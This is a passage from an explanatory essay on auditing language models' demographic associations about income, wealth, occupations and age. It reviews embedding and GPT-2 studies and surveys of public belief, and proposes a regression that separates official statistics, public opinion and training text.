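3. Shuffle the order of any listed answers. Include a few questions with known, uneven answers to check that the model responds to the content.

4. Signal the group both by stating it and by using names. Gaddis's 2017 list gives the education of mothers who chose each name, and a 2022 study by Crabtree and colleagues covers the class that people perceive, as *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) notes. Choose names from every level of education in each group, and ask the model separately which race and class it infers from each. Vary the wording of that check as well, because *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that recognition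 rates depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

5. Use many wordings. If invented incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, estimating the gap between two groups to within $2,000 takes about 770 households per group. Forty wordings with 20 households each would provide enough. Eight hundred repeats of one wording would give a precise answer about that wording only, so the margin of error should reflect how much the gap varies from one wording to another.

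6. Measure random variation by repeating identical prompts, and compare like with like. Morla and colleagues show that when six groups don't differ at all, the distance between the highest and lowest is still about 2.25 times the typical difference between two repeats. They had mistaken a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity in an earlier draft of their own paper.

7. For each format, divide the model's gap by the official gap and publish every result, along with the range that refusals leave open. Call the association stable only if the direction is the same in every format and the sizes are similar. If invented households show twice the official gap and direct answers show the correct one, report that the model exaggerates the gap when it invents households.

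8. Test decisions separately. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that a model's link between a surname and high status was not a reliable guide to whether it would favour that surname in a decision. A bank that wants to know how a model treats loan applicants has to give it loan applications.

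## Do the associations reflect the world, the texts or public opinion?

A language model learns from text that people have written. When it links a group with poverty more strongly than census data justify, it may have picked up the error from that text. The association could reflect the group's measured income or wealth, what the public believes that income or wealth to be, or how often writers describe the group as poor.

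A group's poverty rate, the public's estimate of that rate and the share of texts that describe the group as poor can differ widely. Suppose 12 percent of widows live in poverty, the public thinks 30 percent do, and 70 percent of the sentences about widows' money describe hardship, because journalists seldom write about comfortable widows. A model that gives "poor" a probability of 70 percent would match its training texts exactly, but its figure would be far above both the census rate and the public's estimate.

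### Women's jobs in word embeddings

Early comparisons between text and labour statistics used word embeddings, a simpler technology than today's language models. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, often about 300, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can then calculate whether "nurse" is closer to "she" or "he".

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of a paper that appeared in *Science* the next year, did this for 50 occupations. They used an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and compared each occupation with eight female words, such as "woman" and "daughter", and eight male ones:

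score = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) / standard deviation of all 16 similarities

If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.40 to the female words and 0.25 to the male ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10, it would score 1.5. The real scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2015. Scores calculated the same way for first names that both sexes use, such as Taylor and Jamie, correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

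The embedding also placed names typical of white Americans closer to pleasant words than it did names typical of Black Americans, an association that no census figure could make correct. A close match with the statistics on one subject is therefore weak evidence that the same embedding is accurate on another.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, extended the comparison over time. In an embedding trained on Google News, how far occupation words leaned towards women or men explained 46 percent of the variation in women's share of those jobs in 2015 on a logarithmic scale (a correlation of about 0.68). Words for occupations with equal numbers of women and men had almost no lean. The match was also significant in each decade from 1910 to 1990, using embeddings trained on that decade's texts. As women entered more occupations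 after the 1950s, the words for those occupations moved closer to the words for women.

They found weaker but significant matches for Hispanic and Asian workers, whom they identified by typical surnames. They had to leave out Black workers, because Black and white Americans have largely the same surnames.

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared embedding scores for 62 occupations with British figures from the Office for National Statistics and found a correlation of 0.57. The three studies used different texts, occupations and formulas, so their correlations are hard to compare. All three show that ordinary writing contains a lot of information about who does which job. But an embedding score is not a percentage, and the correlation could be high even if writers exaggerated every gap.

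### GPT-2 and the American labour market

Language models that write sentences can be compared with the statistics more directly. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had the smallest version of GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The Hispanic woman works as a". They generated 7,000 completions for each combination of sex and ethnicity, extracted the job titles, and matched 44 of the 50 most common titles to occupations in the 2019 Current Population Survey.

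The comparison needed an adjustment, because the researchers had prompted for every group equally often and the real workforce is not evenly divided. They scaled each group's results by its true share of workers. They then measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of jobs:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

For women, tau was 0.628. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 81 percent of pairs of jobs, the same job had the higher share of women in both GPT-2's output and the survey.

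GPT-2 also portrayed the jobs as slightly less segregated by gender than they are. In jobs where women were under 25 percent of workers, its share of women was 8.7 percentage points too high on average. In jobs where they were over 75 percent, it was 6.5 points too low.

GPT-2 was fairly accurate about the gender mix within jobs such as nursing, but much less accurate about how women are spread across jobs. It made 14 percent of women waitresses, 11 percent nurses and 6 percent maids, greatly overstating the share who are nurses. Its five most common jobs for women accounted for 41 percent of them, while women's five most common real jobs account for 17 percent. For men, the figures were 24 and 14 percent. Errors in how women are spread across jobs matter more for income than errors in the gender mix within a job, since waitresses and maids are badly paid.

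The adjustment also makes the results for ethnicity look better than they are. Kirk and colleagues report especially small errors for Asian and Black workers, but both groups make up a small share of most occupations. After scaling, a model that ignored ethnicity would give every job the national share of Asian workers, which would be only a few percentage points off for most jobs.

### Writers mention what is unusual

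Kirk and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 put too many women in male-dominated jobs because people write about exceptions. A newspaper may run a story about a female plumber but not about a male one. If so, the text is less segregated than the labour market, and GPT-2's associations reflect the text.

Their results for religion are a clearer case. GPT-2 gave 4 percent of Buddhist men the job of monk. The United States has about 3.75 million Buddhists and roughly 1,000 Buddhist centres and monasteries. If half of those Buddhists are men and 4 percent of the men were monks, there would be about 75 monks for each centre or monastery. Writers mention that a man is Buddhist when they describe a monk, but usually not when they describe an accountant. GPT-2 could therefore have learned correctly how writers use the phrase "Buddhist man" and still have overestimated the share of Buddhist men who are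 monks.

The same thing could happen with money. An article about mortgage lending may identify a family as Latino because the subject is discrimination, while a feature about expensive kitchens may not mention that the family it profiles is Latino. The phrase "Latino family" would then appear near descriptions of hardship more often than Latino families experience hardship.

### What the public believes about income and wealth

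Americans often greatly underestimate racial wealth gaps. Michael Kraus, Derek Rucker and Jennifer Richeson reported in 2017 that both Black and white Americans thought the two groups were more economically equal than they were. In a 2019 follow-up with two colleagues, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,008 adults, who underestimated the 2016 wealth gap by about 80 percentage points. The typical Black family had about $10 for every $100 held by the typical white family, but respondents put the figure at around $90.

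A survey about very high incomes found a different pattern of errors. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) asked Americans what proportion of households in each racial group make more than $500,000 a year. About 200 people answered without seeing any pictures first. Their average estimates were 22.7 percent of white households, 19.9 percent of Asian households, 10.9 percent of Black households and 10.0 percent of Latino households.

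All of these estimates are far too high. AlDahoul and colleagues chose $500,000 because it is slightly above the median income of the top 2 percent of households, which implies that about 1 percent of all households earn that much. People tend to overestimate small percentages, and a slider running from 0 to 100 makes this easy.

The respondents exaggerated the gap between Black and white households in percentage points, but they may have understated it as a ratio. They put the gap in the share earning over $500,000 at 11.8 percentage points. The real gap must be under 2 points, because white households are a majority and their true share can't be much above the overall 1 percent. The respondents also thought Black households were about half as likely as white ones to earn that much. If the true rate for Black households is less than half the white rate, they understated the relative gap,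 as in the surveys about wealth.

The survey's most useful result here is its ranking of the groups. Respondents placed white households above Asian ones, although Asian households have the higher median income and wealth. Two further samples of about 200 people answered the same question after looking at luxury watch advertisements, and also ranked white households first and Asian households second.

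| Rank, richest first | Official median income, 2025 | Survey estimates, income above $500,000 | Llama 2, weakest link with poverty first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asian | White | White |
| 2 | White | Asian | Asian |
| 3 | Hispanic | Black | Black |
| 4 | Black | Latino | Latino |

Llama 2's order matches the survey exactly. This suggests that the model learned popular beliefs about who is rich, but a match across only four groups is weak evidence. The survey's Black and Latino estimates are less than a point apart, and median income is a different measure from the number of households above $500,000. The same order might also appear in the model's training texts for reasons unrelated to public opinion.

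### Are stereotypes accurate?

If popular beliefs about groups were mostly accurate, it would matter little whether a model had learned the beliefs or the facts. Psychologists disagree about how accurate such beliefs are. Lee Jussim, the best-known defender of stereotype accuracy, argues that people's beliefs about groups often correlate at 0.5 or more with measured differences, which is high for social psychology. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) summarises another argument for accuracy, which is that a belief that contradicted what people can observe would not become so widespread.

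Critics reply that false beliefs can spread without any real difference behind them. Xuechunzi Bai, Susan Fiske and Thomas Griffiths argued in 2022 that a good first experience with one group can be enough to create such a belief, because people go back to that group, learn little about the others, and come to believe in a difference that doesn't exist. Other critics object to how accuracy is measured. A correlation can be high when people rank groups correctly but badly misjudge the size of the differences, and researchers have no agreed measure for many stereotyped traits, such as intelligence.

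The survey about $500,000 incomes could support either side. Its order of the four groups has a rank correlation of 0.6 with their official order by median income, which Jussim might count as a success. But its estimates are roughly 10 to 20 times the national rate. The critics' point matters more for checking a model's invented salaries, because these can rank the groups correctly and still be far from the real amounts.

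Even Jussim's work describes beliefs about national character as often inaccurate, and Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) rely on this in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*. They had GPT-4 answer a short personality questionnaire 1,000 times as an American adult, in English, and 1,000 times as a South Korean, in Korean. The simulated Koreans scored lower on all five traits, as real Koreans had in earlier research. Niszczota and colleagues reason that copying inaccurate national stereotypes would not have produced the right differences, so the model must have learned something about real people.

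That inference is not fully supported, because they did not measure what people believe about Americans and Koreans, and a stereotype can be right in a particular case even if national stereotypes are usually wrong. The gaps between the simulated nationalities also differed in size from those in the human data. For openness, the gap was 0.99 standard deviations in the human data and 0.59 in GPT-4's answers. For agreeableness, it was 0.48 in the human data and 0.88 in GPT-4's answers. The agreeableness gap reversed when both simulated nationalities answered in Korean.

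### Evidence from cases where opinion and statistics differ

Garg and colleagues compared the embedding's gender associations for occupations with both people's opinions and official statistics. The opinions came from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), in which ten online workers judged whether each occupation word reflected a gender stereotype. These ratings explained 66 percent of the variation in how strongly the embedding associated occupations with women or men, while the official share of women in each occupation explained 41 percent.

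The ratings and the official figures are related, since people associate nursing with women partly because most nurses are women. Garg and colleagues therefore put both into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. The ratings still predicted the embedding's lean (p < 0.00001), but the official figures no longer did (p > 0.2). The embedding and the ratings also tended to deviate in the same direction from what the official figures would predict for an occupation, with a correlation of 0.65.

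This is good evidence that the text followed the stereotype where it differed from the official figures, but the comparison somewhat favours the stereotype. The workers rated the same single words that the embedding contained, while the official figures describe census categories that the researchers had to match to words, and any mismatch weakens the statistics' apparent effect. The ratings also measure which stereotypes people recognise, and someone can know that plumbers are stereotyped as male without misjudging how many are women.

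Guilbeault and colleagues compared the ages of women and men in US census data and online. In the census data, working women and men had no clear difference in age, and occupations with more women did not have younger workers. But nearly 1.4 million images and videos from the internet consistently showed women as younger than men. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every year of the census data but younger in Google Images.

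The public shares this impression. In an experiment with 459 Americans, a group that had not first looked at pictures of the occupations guessed that workers' average age was 2.15 years lower in occupations they thought mostly employed women. Language models showed the same pattern. Across 3,495 social roles, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", the more strongly GPT-2 Large associated a role with men, the more strongly it tended to associate it with old age (a correlation of 0.87). When GPT-4o mini wrote 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in the same 54 occupations, the women were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience, so an employer who bases pay on experience would offer them less.

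In this case the models' associations match those in the media and among the public, but not the census data. Even accurate texts can produce this error. On the film website IMDb, female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than male ones by their true ages, so a model can learn misleading associations about women who work in offices from writing about film stars. The models had also learned some of the real pattern, since GPT-2 Large's associations helped to predict the ages of women and men in census data.

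Separating opinion from text is harder because each influences the other. In the same experiment, people who searched for pictures of an occupation and chose one of a woman estimated the average age of people in that occupation as 5.5 years lower than those who chose one of a man. People then write more text, and companies train later models on it.

### A test for wealth

The Black-white wealth gap is a good subject for a similar test because public opinion and the statistics are so far apart. In 2025, the median Black household had $11 for every $100 of the median white household's net worth. Suppose a new survey found that the public still put the figure at $90. A researcher could then locate a model's answer between the two:

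position = (model's figure − official figure) / (public's figure − official figure)

A position of 0 matches the statistics, and 1 matches the public's estimate. If a model's invented households implied $60, its position would be (60 − 11) / (90 − 11), or 0.62.

This one gap is not enough, because a model that gave every household about the same wealth would produce a ratio close to 1 without having learned anything about public opinion. Comparing Asian and white households would help to identify such a model. That model would give the two groups roughly equal wealth, while a model that followed the survey on high incomes would put white households ahead. The test therefore needs many groups, including some whose wealth the public overestimates and some whose wealth it underestimates.

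With 40 or more groups, researchers could fit a regression like Garg and colleagues', with one more term:

model's figure = a + b × official figure + c × public's figure + d × share of poverty in texts

The coefficients b, c and d show how closely the model follows each source when the other two stay the same. If the official and public figures correlate at 0.8 across groups, separating their effects takes about 2.8 times as many groups as if they were uncorrelated (1 / (1 − 0.8²)). Choosing groups about which the public is most mistaken would make the effects easier to separate.

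The public's figure should come from a representative sample who answer the same question as the model, word for word. A separate question could ask what respondents think most other Americans believe, because a writer may repeat a stereotype without sharing it. For the texts, researchers need a model whose developers have published its training data. They could find the sentences that mention a group's finances and calculate:

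share of poverty in texts = sentences describing the group as poor / sentences describing it as poor or rich

Researchers should separately count sentences that report a wealth statistic, because a few hundred articles with the correct ratio may be enough for a model to learn it, even if thousands of stories give another impression.

The results could also depend on the form of the question. Llama 2's word probabilities had the same order as the public's estimates, but the ten-to-one wealth ratio in its written explanation was close to the official figure and far from the public's. Researchers should therefore run the regression separately for each form of question.

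A regression can't show that the texts caused the model's answers. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same text, except that the second model's copy would omit half of the stories about hardship in one group and keep every sentence with a statistic. If the second model invented richer households for that group than the first did, but both gave the same answer when asked directly for the group's median wealth, the stories would be shaping the model's fiction and the statistics its factual answers.
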